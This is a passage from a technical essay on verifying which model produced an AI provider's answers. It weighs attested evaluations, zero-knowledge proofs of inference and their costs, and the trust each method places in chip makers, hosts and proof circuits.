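Liability worked perfectly in the laboratory because the software blocked any treatment that wouldn't solve the problem. An AI provider can't guarantee that every answer will be right. It can only pay compensation afterwards, once someone has established that an answer was wrong. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability is hard to impose when a court can't measure the result, as with pain, or when the result depends partly on the customer. AI services often have both problems. A court would struggle to measure the quality of general advice, and a vague prompt can lead to a poor answer.

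The students also learned after each round whether the treatment had worked. But someone who reads an AI summary of a long contract may never find out that the summary left out an important clause. A customer who doesn't find out can't claim compensation and has no reason to switch providers.

Other differences make verifiability look more useful than it did in the experiment. The sellers in the laboratory decided which treatment to supply, but an API customer usually orders a model by name. Verifiability prevents the provider from charging for that model while secretly running a smaller one. Such overcharging did little harm to the students because the two prices were usually close together, but the price difference between a leading model and a small open one can be much larger.

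The laboratory seller is more like a service that decides for itself whether to send a question to a cheap or an expensive model. A proof would show which model the service picked, but not whether the question needed the expensive one.

Dulleck and colleagues also mention goods their experiment didn't cover, such as tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods. The buyer can't see whether the seller kept to the method, as with eggs from a barn. A hospital that may use only an approved model is in the same position. It needs the process itself to be right, and a proof can give it the evidence it lacks.

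### Tying a test score to a model

Supporters reply that evidence of process can be combined with evidence of quality. A model's test score is evidence of quality, but it is no use to customers if the provider serves them a weaker model than the one it tested. The provider can address this by publishing the score with a proof that it came from a model with a certain hash, and later proving that the customer's answer came from a model with the same hash.

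South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used zero-knowledge proofs to verify a model's test results while keeping its weights secret. The provider proves that each test answer came from the model. It can publish all of these proofs, or add a further proof that reveals only the total score. When the model is in use, customers get their answers immediately. A customer who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that it came from the tested model.

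The team tried the method on eight kinds of model, from linear regression to a small language model, a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters, which they ran on a sample of programming problems. Proving the generation of a single token took 46 minutes, and checking the proof took less than three seconds. Later systems such as zkLLM have handled far larger models.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted hardware instead. The system is meant for an auditor and a model company that don't trust each other. The auditor doesn't want the company to see the test questions in advance and train its model on them, and the company doesn't want the auditor to copy the weights. Both send their data encrypted to a trusted execution environment, which runs the test and signs the score together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The signed result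 goes into a public log.

When a customer later uses the service, the protected program loads the model only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the test score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use this evidence in court after an accident to show that the audited model was driving. The system would also catch honest mistakes, such as installing the wrong version.

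A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B responded to 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It correctly answered 51.4% of the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It gave toxic responses to 2.4% of the prompts from the second benchmark, and its summaries for the third scored 0.47 for similarity to reference texts.

For comparison, the team ran the same 4-bit model twice on ordinary machines. It scored 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU, and they attribute the differences to random token sampling. The attestation shows that the model scored 51.4% in one run, but another run could easily have scored a few points higher or lower.

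The system also lets a company audit a quantized copy of its model and serve the original, with an attestation that the copy came from the original. The two can get noticeably different scores. The 16-bit version of Llama scored 58.9% on MMLU, more than seven points higher than the quantized copy, partly because it ran with a different context size. A customer using the 16-bit model would have seen the quantized copy's lower score.

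The prototype ran on ordinary processors, which are slow for language models. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, both in their protected modes. The evidence for a test score contains hashes of the model, its tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the test data and the score.

Large test datasets may have to stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could change a record after the program has hashed the file. PAL*M therefore hashes each record with its position in the list when the program reads it, and multiplies the hashes. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the program can read the records in random order. If the owner alters a record or swaps two, the product changes.

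Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL*M on MMLU and on 3,003 German–English translation examples, with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4-Mini. They published running times but not the models' scores. PAL*M's measurements added 0.9% to 11.2% to the running time for MMLU and at most 0.5% for translation, compared with the same protected machine without PAL*M. They note that a verifier can combine several attestations, so the evidence for a test score and for an answer can refer to the same model hash.

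### From the average to the next answer

A reliable test score is still an average. Suppose a provider can prove that its model answers 95% of test questions correctly. If customers ask 1,000 similar questions, about 50 of the answers will be wrong. All 1,000 will come with valid evidence that this model wrote them, so the evidence won't help anyone find the mistakes.

Customers may also ask questions that the test didn't cover. South and colleagues point out that benchmarks often miss unusual cases, such as bias against people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. They conclude that an attested evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

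Keeping the individual test answers secret can make this problem worse. South and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition system that is much more accurate for white and male faces. Anyone with all the test results can discover the difference. A proof that reveals only the overall accuracy protects the provider's data but hides the bias. If the test questions are secret too, an outsider can't interpret the score from the number alone.

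These methods answer part of the sceptics' objection. They stop a provider from advertising one model's score while serving another, and customers who use a service often will benefit from the higher average quality of its answers. But a customer who needs to know whether a particular answer is right still has to check that answer.

### Answers that carry their own evidence

Some answers are easy to check. If a model says that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying. The customer doesn't need to know which model found the factors.

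The same is true of much harder mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an outside mathematician's computer checks also confirmed the result.

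Nobody needs a record of which model wrote those lines to accept the result, because the theorem would be just as true if another model had written half of them. If the proof had contained a gap, even perfect evidence that Claude wrote it would not have made it valid.

People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. Proofs of inference need a similar check that the equations describe the intended model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) separates this from the question of whether anyone could prove a false statement about those equations. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, while the equations for a language model have to describe every operation in it.

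Most useful outputs are harder to check than a Lean proof. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes difficulties even in fields considered easy to check. Software that compares mathematical answers can fail to recognise that two expressions are equal. Code needs an environment for running tests, and engineering designs may need slow simulations. The paper lists healthcare among the fields in which checking is hardest.

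A medical summary shows how much evidence about the model can help. Suppose that a hospital uses AI to summarise patients' records. In tests, the approved model made a serious error in 2% of summaries and a cheaper model made one in 10%. A doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that the provider has switched to the cheaper model. From the doctor's point of view, the chance of a serious error in the next summary is

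0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

Valid evidence that the approved model wrote the summary lowers the estimated chance of a serious error from 3.6% to 2%. The hospital would then expect 20 serious errors in 1,000 summaries instead of 36, so the evidence is worth having.

The doctor, however, has one summary and one patient. According to the summary, the patient has no drug allergies. To check this, the doctor has to search the record or ask the patient. If page 140 of the record describes a severe reaction to penicillin, the summary is wrong, no matter which model wrote it.

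Evidence of process becomes useful again once someone has found the error. If the provider committed to the model's input, the hospital can check whether page 140 was in it. It can then tell whether the model overlooked the allergy or the hospital's own software left out the page.

The summary could also cite a page of the record as evidence for each statement, so the doctor could check a diagnosis or a dose in seconds. This works less well for "no drug allergies", because no single page can show that the rest of the record doesn't mention an allergy.

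## What each method costs on language models

A hospital that wants evidence of which model wrote its summaries has to pay for extra computing, directly or through the provider's prices. Attestation can raise the cost of an answer by a third or more. Re-running a sample of a large provider's answers can add less than 1%. A mathematical proof takes tens to thousands of times as much computing as generating the answer.

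Proofs now take less computation, though, and cover much larger models. In 2024, zkLLM handled models with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which has proved results from the 400.7-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, according to *Sable*, which presents a competing system. In August 2026, Attestable published figures for Gemma 4 31B, which is between those two sizes, and noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* collects them.

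| System | Model | Hardware | Time | Memory | Evidence | Time to check | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (proof) | 13B | One A100 | 803 s per 2,048 tokens | Within 40 GB | Under 200 kB | — | Sun and colleagues |
| DeepProve (proof) | Gemma 3 270M | CPU server | 86 tokens a minute | 60–260 GB | 13–18 MB | 1–3.7 s | Gailly and colleagues; memory and size by Xia and colleagues |
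| zkAgent (proof) | GPT-2 | CPU server | 0.4 s per token | — | — | 0.42 s | Wang and colleagues |
| Attestable (proof) | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 53 tokens a second | Unpublished | 4.4–7.9 MiB | 0.16–0.65 s | Attestable |
| Sable (proof) | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s per 4,096 tokens | Up to 188 GB | 135 MiB | 19 s | *Sable* |
| FlashProve (proof) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7B | One H100 | 111 tokens a second | About 260 GB | 18.8 MB | — | Anthropic |
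| ENCLAVEX (attestation) | 8B | H200 | 35–63% throughput overhead | — | — | — | Schambach and colleagues |
| TOPLOC (re-run) | Up to 10B | A100, RTX 4090 | — | A second copy of the model | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | One pass over the answer | *TOPLOC* |
| Token-DiFR (re-run) | 8B–30B | A100, H200 | None for the provider | A second copy of the model | A random seed | One pass over the answer | Karvonen and colleagues |

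The speeds in this table don't all measure the same thing. FlashProve works on batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each, so at 111 tokens a second a batch takes about 220 seconds. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only the one predicted token that follows the text, while a Sable proof checks every token of a reply, including the decision to stop.

### One proof for 2,000 tokens

Some alarming estimates of proving time come from multiplying the cost of one forward pass by the length of the answer. zkLLM takes 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens. If each token of a 2,000-token answer needed its own proof at that price, the whole answer would take

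803 × 2,000 = 1,606,000 seconds, or about 18.6 days

The first passes would cover shorter texts, but the time wouldn't fall in proportion to the length. When Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM on a smaller model, halving the text from 2,048 to 1,024 tokens cut the time by 30%.

A single proof over the finished text needs only one such pass, which takes about 13 minutes at zkLLM's speed. This cuts proving time by a factor of nearly 2,000 without a faster proof system.

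Wang and colleagues measured this effect with zkAgent. On a 512-token text, their prover took 0.4 seconds per token, or about three and a half minutes in total. That is 767 times as fast as zkGPT, which proves one token at a time and would need about 44 hours. Checking the proof took 0.42 seconds, down from 73 minutes with zkGPT. In a test on a real coding assistant, proving took 100 seconds.

noze gives another example of the multiplication. A 2025 preprint reports 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which comes to more than 41 hours for 1,000 tokens. That figure is for a single processor core, and it assumes that the cost per token stays constant, which the preprint did not measure.

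### Independent measurements

Most of the proof times in the table come from the systems' own developers. Xia and colleagues at Shenzhen University ran several public provers on their own machines. Under matching settings, DeepProve reached 57 tokens a minute on the small Gemma model, close to the 64 that Gailly and colleagues had reported.

zkLLM did worse. One layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens, so all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes. That is nearly twice the 803 seconds that Sun and colleagues reported for a model almost twice as large. The Shenzhen team used a slower type of A100 and a reworked version of the code, so this was not an exact repeat. The reworked code also accepted proofs after the team had altered the weights, and fixing that could add to the time.

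Proving one layer with 2,048 tokens took 47.8 seconds, 249 times as long as the plain computation. With 1,024 tokens, it took 341 times as long. The first ratio implies that the plain computation took 0.19 seconds, which is realistic for the whole model but very slow for one layer, because an A100 can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and a pass through all 32 layers takes about 28 trillion. If the team divided by the time for the whole model, the full proof would take about 32 × 249, or roughly 8,000, times as long as the plain computation.

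Memory was the first hard limit the team met. DeepProve failed on a graphics card with 40 gigabytes but ran on one with 80. It also needed 60 gigabytes of the server's main memory for a 64-token text and 260 for 1,024 tokens, although the model's weights take only about half a gigabyte at 16 bits. A proof has to account for every intermediate value and table lookup, which take far more room than the weights. The team could not get DeepProve to prove a 7-billion-parameter model in any configuration.

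Newer provers use memory much more efficiently. A proof for 16,384 tokens of text from Qwen2.5-32B involves about 600 billion committed numbers, which would fill 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. Instead of storing them all, *Sable* works through the model one layer at a time and recalculates values when it needs them again, so it never uses more than 188 gigabytes of main memory. FlashProve needs about as much main memory for Llama 4 Maverick as DeepProve did for a model 1/1,500 the size.

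The step that takes the most proving time varies with the system and the number of tokens. In zkLLM with 1,024 tokens, opening commitments (proving that values match the published fingerprint) took the largest share, 36%. With 2,048 tokens, recomputing the model in finite-field arithmetic took 44% and opening commitments took 26%. In another prover, Xia and colleagues found that sumcheck took more than 80% of the time.

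Special hardware for one step therefore speeds up the whole proof less than it speeds up that step. If a chip made that 26% of the work instantaneous, zkLLM would run only about 1.3 times as fast. One published accelerator made sumcheck almost eight times as fast but whole proofs at most 1.64 times as fast. Xia and colleagues also tried four software improvements on zkLLM, which together cut the proving time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Of the 20 hardware designs they reviewed, only three had been tested on neural networks, all for image recognition.

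### Provers for models of about 30 billion parameters

Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for one text of 16,000 tokens, and 77 for a batch of four texts of 4,000 tokens each. If these rates count every token in the text, the 16,000-token text takes about five minutes. The company calls the results "alpha" and expects to improve them. Its system accepts at most 16,000 tokens, one sixteenth of Gemma 4 31B's context window, and converts matrix products to 8-bit integers. As noze points out, Attestable has published neither the total proving time nor the memory required.

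Attestable's speeds are easier to believe because Sable, which has public code, reached similar speeds on a model of almost the same size. Sable proved one text of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds (41 tokens a second) and four texts of 4,096 tokens each in 253 seconds (65 tokens a second). Attestable's rates, measured on a different chip, are 29% and 19% higher. A gap of that size could come from better engineering or from weaker security settings, but Attestable has not disclosed its settings.

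Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, so a company with secret weights would leak them after about 20,000 proofs. For now, the system suits open models and auditors who are allowed to see the weights. *Sable* puts the cost of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens.

Developers compare their provers with different kinds of ordinary computation. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own integer version of the model needs for the same tokens. For FlashProve, *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives a ratio of 71 to 93, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives 70 to 95. Song's figure compares proving time with the time a well-tuned server with eight H100s takes to read a text. These ratios don't show which system is better, because the same prover has a higher ratio when the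 baseline is faster. Servers also use their chips less efficiently when they write an answer token by token than when they read a text, so FlashProve's ratio would be lower if it were measured against the full server time for a long answer.

Ratios can also be wrong. noze found a paper that reported a slowdown of about 1,000 times, but its two timings, 0.6 and 0.008 seconds, differ by a factor of 75.

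Converting a model to integers also changes its answers. Earlier tests on GPT-2 found that perplexity rose by 1% or less, but *Sable* reports a rise of 8.3% for Qwen2.5-32B. It also reports that the integer model's top-scoring token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. At that rate, the two models would on average disagree after about seven tokens. The changed answers aren't necessarily worse, though. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

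Proving has nevertheless become much faster since zkLLM. Sable takes between 1/64 and 1/40 of zkLLM's time per parameter and token, although part of this gain comes from a newer chip. FlashProve is about as fast as Sable for each parameter that the model uses, and it does keep the weights secret. Some other published figures are only forecasts. For example, Wang's figure of about two minutes for a NanoZK proof of GPT-2 on 12 processors is projected from tests on much smaller layers.

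### Attestation and sampling

Attestation takes far less computing power than a proof. Schambach and colleagues measured a 35% to 63% drop in throughput for an 8-billion-parameter model. With a drop of that size, a provider would need 1.5 to 2.7 times as many chips to serve the same traffic. The evidence, a signed report and a chain of certificates, is small, and a customer's computer can check it almost instantly.

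The overhead measured on an 8-billion-parameter model may not predict the overhead on larger ones. Much of it comes from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU. A larger model does more arithmetic for each byte transferred, which should reduce the overhead. But it also has to be split across several GPUs, and encrypting the data sent between them adds work.

Re-running places an even smaller burden on the provider. *TOPLOC*'s fingerprints for a 4,096-token answer take up about 33 kilobytes. The main expense is the checker's hardware, which needs enough memory to hold the whole model. The amount of computing depends on how many answers are checked. Cankaya's sample of 3,200 is 0.32% of a million answers and a negligible share of a billion.

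Sampling makes proofs affordable as well. At Sable's price, the 299 checks needed to catch a provider that falsifies 1% of its answers would cost about $19, if each proof covers 4,096 tokens. The provider would have to serve the integer model. If a prover takes 50 times as long as the plain computation, proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 5% to the computing bill.

FlashProve-Next (Song) instead samples within a single answer. The provider runs its normal floating-point model, and the system records intermediate values and proves randomly chosen blocks of the computation, within a tolerance for rounding. By default, it is designed to catch a provider that falsifies at least half of the computation. A random block misses such cheating at most half the time, so the chance that 105 blocks all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even with 2⁶⁴ private attempts, a provider would have at most about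 a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success. The system draws three such samples, or 315 blocks in total. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth raises the total to 2,073 blocks, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

Even with a smaller sample of 153 blocks, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on one GPU. Sable proves a 4,096-token text from a model about 50 times as large in a fifth of that time, but it hides nothing and requires the integer model. Checking random paths, as Anchuri and colleagues do, adds only milliseconds to the provider's work but gives a weaker guarantee.

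### The largest models

Kimi K2, an open model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 30 times as many as Gemma 4 31B but only two and a half times as many as Llama 4 Maverick. Kimi K2 and Maverick are both mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token and Maverick about 16 billion, so each needs about as much arithmetic per token as a much smaller model.

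Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, but this reduces proving time less than it reduces arithmetic. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters, while Qwen3-32B uses all of them. *Sable* took 84.7 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from the first model and 121.8 seconds for the second. The mixture of experts therefore took 70% of the time for about a tenth of the arithmetic. One likely reason is that the tokens in a long text use different parts of the model, so the proof has to cover nearly all the weights. FlashProve does better. For each parameter used, it takes a sixth to an eleventh of the time that Sable takes on its mixture of experts.

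If FlashProve's proving time grew in proportion to the parameters used per token, it would prove Kimi K2 at about 56 tokens a second on one H100. Kimi K2's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so the prover would need considerably more memory than the 260 gigabytes it uses for Maverick, but large servers have that much main memory. A proof for an open model of this size therefore looks possible, though this is an extrapolation from one model.

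FlashProve's result for Maverick is better evidence about large mixtures of experts than *ZK-DeepSeek*, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*. ZK-DeepSeek's name doesn't show that it reached this scale earlier, because DeepSeek has released models ranging from about one billion to 671 billion parameters. The comparison of published costs by Xia and colleagues doesn't include a time for ZK-DeepSeek.

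Long texts may be a bigger obstacle than large models. The work in the attention step grows with the square of the length. Sable's three timings for Qwen2.5-32B fit the formula

T ≈ 39 + 0.0101 L + 0.00000072 L²

where T is the proving time in seconds and L is the number of tokens. At 16,384 tokens, the squared term makes up about half of the total, which agrees with the share that *Sable* gives for attention. At 262,144 tokens, the length that Gemma 4 31B can read, the formula gives about 14.5 hours. The text would be 16 times as long as the longest one in Sable's tests, and the proof would take about 130 times as long. Models in which most layers look only at nearby tokens would do better. FlashProve's published speed is for texts of just 1,024 tokens, so it gives little idea of how the system would cope with a long document.

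Proving several texts together takes less time per text because they share the fixed overhead. Sable's first 4,096-token text takes 92.5 seconds, but each further text in the batch adds only about 54. FlashProve does the same with batches of 24. Customers may have to wait for a batch to fill, so batching suits audits better than live conversations. Dividing the work among several computers can also shorten the wait. Gailly and colleagues raised DeepProve's speed to 1,855 tokens a minute this way, which also reduced the memory each computer needed.

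Proving every answer from a leading model would still be extremely expensive. At FlashProve's ratio, a provider would need roughly 70 to 95 chips generating proofs for each chip that reads prompts. Proving a small sample of answers is much more realistic.

A proof of one complete answer from an open trillion-parameter model would settle most of the remaining doubt about feasibility. The answer should be at least 100,000 tokens long, and the proof should cover every token the model chose. An outside team should run the test and publish the memory use, the proof size, the integer model's accuracy, and the total chip time compared with what a well-tuned commercial server needs to write the same answer. If the proof took less than 100 times as much chip time as the answer, a provider could prove one answer in 10,000 for under 1% of its computing budget.

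## Whom the verifier must still trust

Proofs, attestations and re-runs all spare a customer from relying on the provider's word, but each relies on something else, such as a set of equations, a chip maker or an auditor. The evidence is worthless if the party that wants to cheat controls whatever it relies on. For each method, the following must hold:

- Attested hardware: the chip maker keeps its root key safe, the firmware has no exploitable flaw, the published reference values describe honest software, nobody has tampered with the machine, and the customer's connection ends at the machine that supplied the evidence.
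- Mathematical proof: the underlying mathematical problem really is hard, the equations describe the intended computation, and the software that checks proofs works.
- Re-execution: whoever repeats the work is honest, has the right weights, and picks answers that the provider could not have predicted.

### The chip maker's key, firmware and reference values

Every attestation leads back through a chain of signatures to a root key that the chip maker holds. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that the maker also knows either the key that signs a machine's reports or the secret behind that key. In principle, Intel or a thief with its keys could sign evidence for a machine that doesn't exist, and no signature check would reveal the forgery. But Intel has nothing to gain from helping a small hosting company pass off a 4-bit model as the original. Most business customers can therefore accept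 this risk, though rival states may not.

Firmware flaws are a more practical worry. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a weakness in AMD's server processors that let a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports without physical access. In August, Intel (2026) released updates for high-severity flaws in the firmware that manages its protected virtual machines. The software customers use to check attestations can fail too. Intel (2026) disclosed that its library for checking them could omit details customers need to judge a machine's security.

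Attestation reports list firmware versions, so a customer can refuse machines that lack a security update. This helps only after someone has found and published the flaw, and it doesn't make older attestations trustworthy. If a hospital has kept two years of attestations and researchers then discover that the firmware allowed forgery, the hospital can no longer rely on those records alone.

Outsiders can examine only part of NVIDIA's protected mode. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), public information about it is fragmentary, and only one component, a driver module, is open source. The paper offers informed speculation about the parts that experiments couldn't reach.

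A match with the reference values shows only that a machine runs what somebody published. Someone competent still has to read the source code and check it for hidden functions. Because outsiders can rebuild Cohere's software, its customers need to trust only that at least one capable outsider has checked it. If only the provider knows the reference values, the evidence is little better than a signed promise from the provider.

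### Physical control of the machine

Chip makers acknowledge limits to their guarantees. According to ksayid's *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, NVIDIA's GPUs are not guaranteed to protect against someone opening the chip package to reach its memory, or against denial of service, since a server's owner can always switch it off. NVIDIA's release notes for the H100 also list as a known issue that a sophisticated attacker with physical access, or with full control of the server's software, might record encrypted data and try to break the encryption. NVIDIA advises users to restart their virtual machines to get new keys.

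AMD also excludes known side channels, which are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as its timing. AMD's advisory *SNPeek* places every technique from a research toolkit in this category. Such leaks mainly threaten the privacy of prompts, and would undermine a process claim only if they exposed a signing key.

Researchers with physical access to servers defeated the current TEEs of both Intel and AMD in October 2025 and again in September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that both companies responded to the 2025 result by saying that their guarantees do not cover physical attacks. Intel (2025) said the result did not change its earlier position. The same research also defeated attestation of NVIDIA GPUs, because the GPU's evidence depends on the protected virtual machine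 that checks it.

A vendor may still patch a flaw that its guarantee excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that requires physical access and lies outside the company's guarantee. AMD released firmware updates for it anyway, starting in December 2025.

### When the owner is the adversary

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE lets different parties run a chip, secure it and control the data. If a hospital rents a protected machine from Microsoft, Microsoft runs the chip, Intel or AMD secures it, and the hospital controls the data.

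When the aim is privacy, the machine's owner often wants the data protected too. Microsoft has sold the protection, would lose customers if it failed, and guards its buildings against intruders. The hospital mainly fears a hacker or a dishonest employee. KU Leuven (2025) lists data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to physical access. An attacker using either route would have to reach the machine that handles the hospital's data without the owner noticing.

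When a provider uses its own servers to prove its own honesty, however, locks and guards don't stop it from tampering with them. It can work on a server in private for as long as it likes. If it can extract the signing key from any one of its chips, it can produce valid-looking evidence for answers that it computed on cheap, unprotected hardware. It pays for the attack only once and saves money on every later answer.

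A provider that forged an attestation would also take a larger legal risk than one that served an 8-bit copy of the model, because a forgery would be hard to explain as a configuration error. Many companies that would quietly serve the 8-bit copy would probably not forge an attestation. Attestation therefore makes cheating harder and riskier even for the hardware's owner, but it doesn't rule it out as it might for an outsider.

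### Independent hosts, seals and revocation

The provider can put its model in a data centre that belongs to someone with no stake in the claim. An ordinary attestation shows what code is running but not who holds the machine, so the customer also needs evidence of the location. Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, supplies it in two steps:

1. The hosting company reads each processor's unique identifier from data that the chip maker has signed, and issues its own certificate for that identifier.
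2. The customer's software checks the attestation as usual, then checks that the identifier in it matches the one in the host's certificate.

A key from a chip in the provider's own building would fail the second check, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to a different identifier. The check added about five milliseconds in tests on Intel machines.

Intel's version lets any owner vouch for their own machines but works only with Intel chips, while AMD's is meant for cloud companies that have registered with AMD. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Its members can visit a machine to confirm where it is, and a majority must approve each new entry.

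All of these schemes move trust to the host. Sakurai explicitly leaves out attackers who can reach the host's machines. A company that runs its own models in its own data centres, as Google does, would be vouching for itself.

Another reply is that hardware only has to reveal tampering, not prevent it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, defends this standard by analogy with nuclear inspections. An auditor could seal a provider's servers and return without warning to check the seals. A hosting company would have good reason not to break the seals if it expected to lose its contracts for doing so. But the seals protect a remote customer only if an honest inspector checks them.

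Revocation limits the damage from a stolen key once the theft is discovered. Keysight (2025) points out that each Intel processor with the older SGX protection has its own attestation key, so a leak exposes the identity of only one chip, and the vendor can stop accepting that key. But a theft may go undetected, because a verifier can't tell from an attestation whether a stolen key signed it, and a provider that had extracted its own key wouldn't disclose it.

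A customer can also require evidence from chips by different makers, as Apple does for some components. If each maker had an independent 1% chance of losing its root key, the chance of both losing theirs would be 0.01%. This calculation doesn't cover attacks by an owner with physical access to both chips. Researchers have defeated Intel's and AMD's TEEs in the same way, so an owner that could break one could probably break the other.

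### Which machine the customer has reached

Even a sound machine is of little use to a customer who is connected to a different one. Web connections use a protocol called TLS, which begins with a handshake, an exchange of messages in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. Many attested services send their evidence during this handshake.

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), Sardar, Bu and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks, to analyze seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection. None of them prevented a client from accepting evidence from one machine while connected to another. Products from several companies were vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing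 for WhatsApp.

The published vulnerability has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare it with six known hardware weaknesses that score between 2.5 and 5.9, and conclude that attested connections are among the weakest links in the technology. The comparison doesn't show that these connections are weaker than the hardware's defences against its owner, because two of the physical attacks on the list have no score.

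Sources disagree about how serious the flaw is. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a reply from Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, accepts the finding but says it concerns one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Sakurai argues that attacking a well-built connection requires a private key from inside the TEE, and that stealing one takes physical access. If so, an independent host would solve this problem too. Sardar and colleagues say the flaw matters even without physical access.

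The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, has a working group, SEAT, for attested connections. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) sets out what such a standard should achieve. In July 2026, the editors of one vulnerable draft withdrew it, a day after an industry group archived its own vulnerable code. Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the evidence after the handshake. FOSDEM's *Standardization and Open-source Implementation of Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* describes a candidate standard that does this.

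*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair that leaves existing applications unchanged. The system attests that the server's temporary key for the connection came from inside the protected machine, and holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds. More repairs may be necessary, because Sardar and colleagues expect to publish ten further vulnerabilities and give the worst a preliminary severity score of 9.8.

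This flaw is more serious for privacy than for process claims. If a customer's prompt reaches the wrong machine, its confidentiality is lost. But if the attested machine signs each answer together with the prompt and the hash of the weights, the customer can check the signature whatever route the answer took.

### The equations behind a proof

A mathematical proof doesn't require the verifier to trust the machine's owner. Even if the provider has altered the hardware, a false statement will still fail the check if the cryptography and the equations are sound.

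The cryptography is the safer of these assumptions for now. A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem, so its owner could forge proofs in systems like zkLLM that use elliptic curves. The commitment would still hide the weights, because its random term makes it consistent with any set of weights. Xia and colleagues note that systems built on hash functions avoid elliptic curves and would plausibly resist quantum computers. A proof reliably dated to before such computers existed would also still be good evidence.

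Mistakes in the equations, which engineers call the circuit, are more likely. In the earlier example of rounding, the provider had to reduce 38,203 to 382 and show that the remainder, 3, lay between −50 and 49. Suppose the programmer forgot the condition on the remainder. The provider could then claim that the rounded value was 400, because

38,203 = 400 × 100 − 1,797

is also true. By choosing false roundings throughout the model, a dishonest provider could steer the answer, and every proof would still pass.

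This kind of mistake is common. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 141 vulnerabilities in real proof systems, mostly from blockchain projects. Most were in the circuits rather than the underlying cryptography, usually because a condition was missing. The count doesn't give a failure rate, because many of the bugs came from audits meant to find them. Blockchain circuits protect large sums of money and attract many auditors. Provers for language models are newer and few outsiders have examined them, so they may be more likely to have flaws like the one that let the reworked zkLLM code accept altered weights.

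The provider may also plant a flaw deliberately. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that someone can design a circuit so that a standard sumcheck-based system accepts a false statement once hashes replace the verifier's random challenges. Customers therefore have reason to be wary of circuits that only the provider has reviewed.

The customer depends on the circuit and on the program that checks proofs. Bugs in the software that generates proofs matter less to the customer, because a dishonest provider can write its own prover and a sound system has to withstand any prover. Such bugs can still hurt the provider, for example by leaking its weights. The circuit and the checking program can both be public, and a second team can write another checking program from the same specification and compare the results. Nobody outside Attestable can do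 this for its proof system, which is undisclosed.

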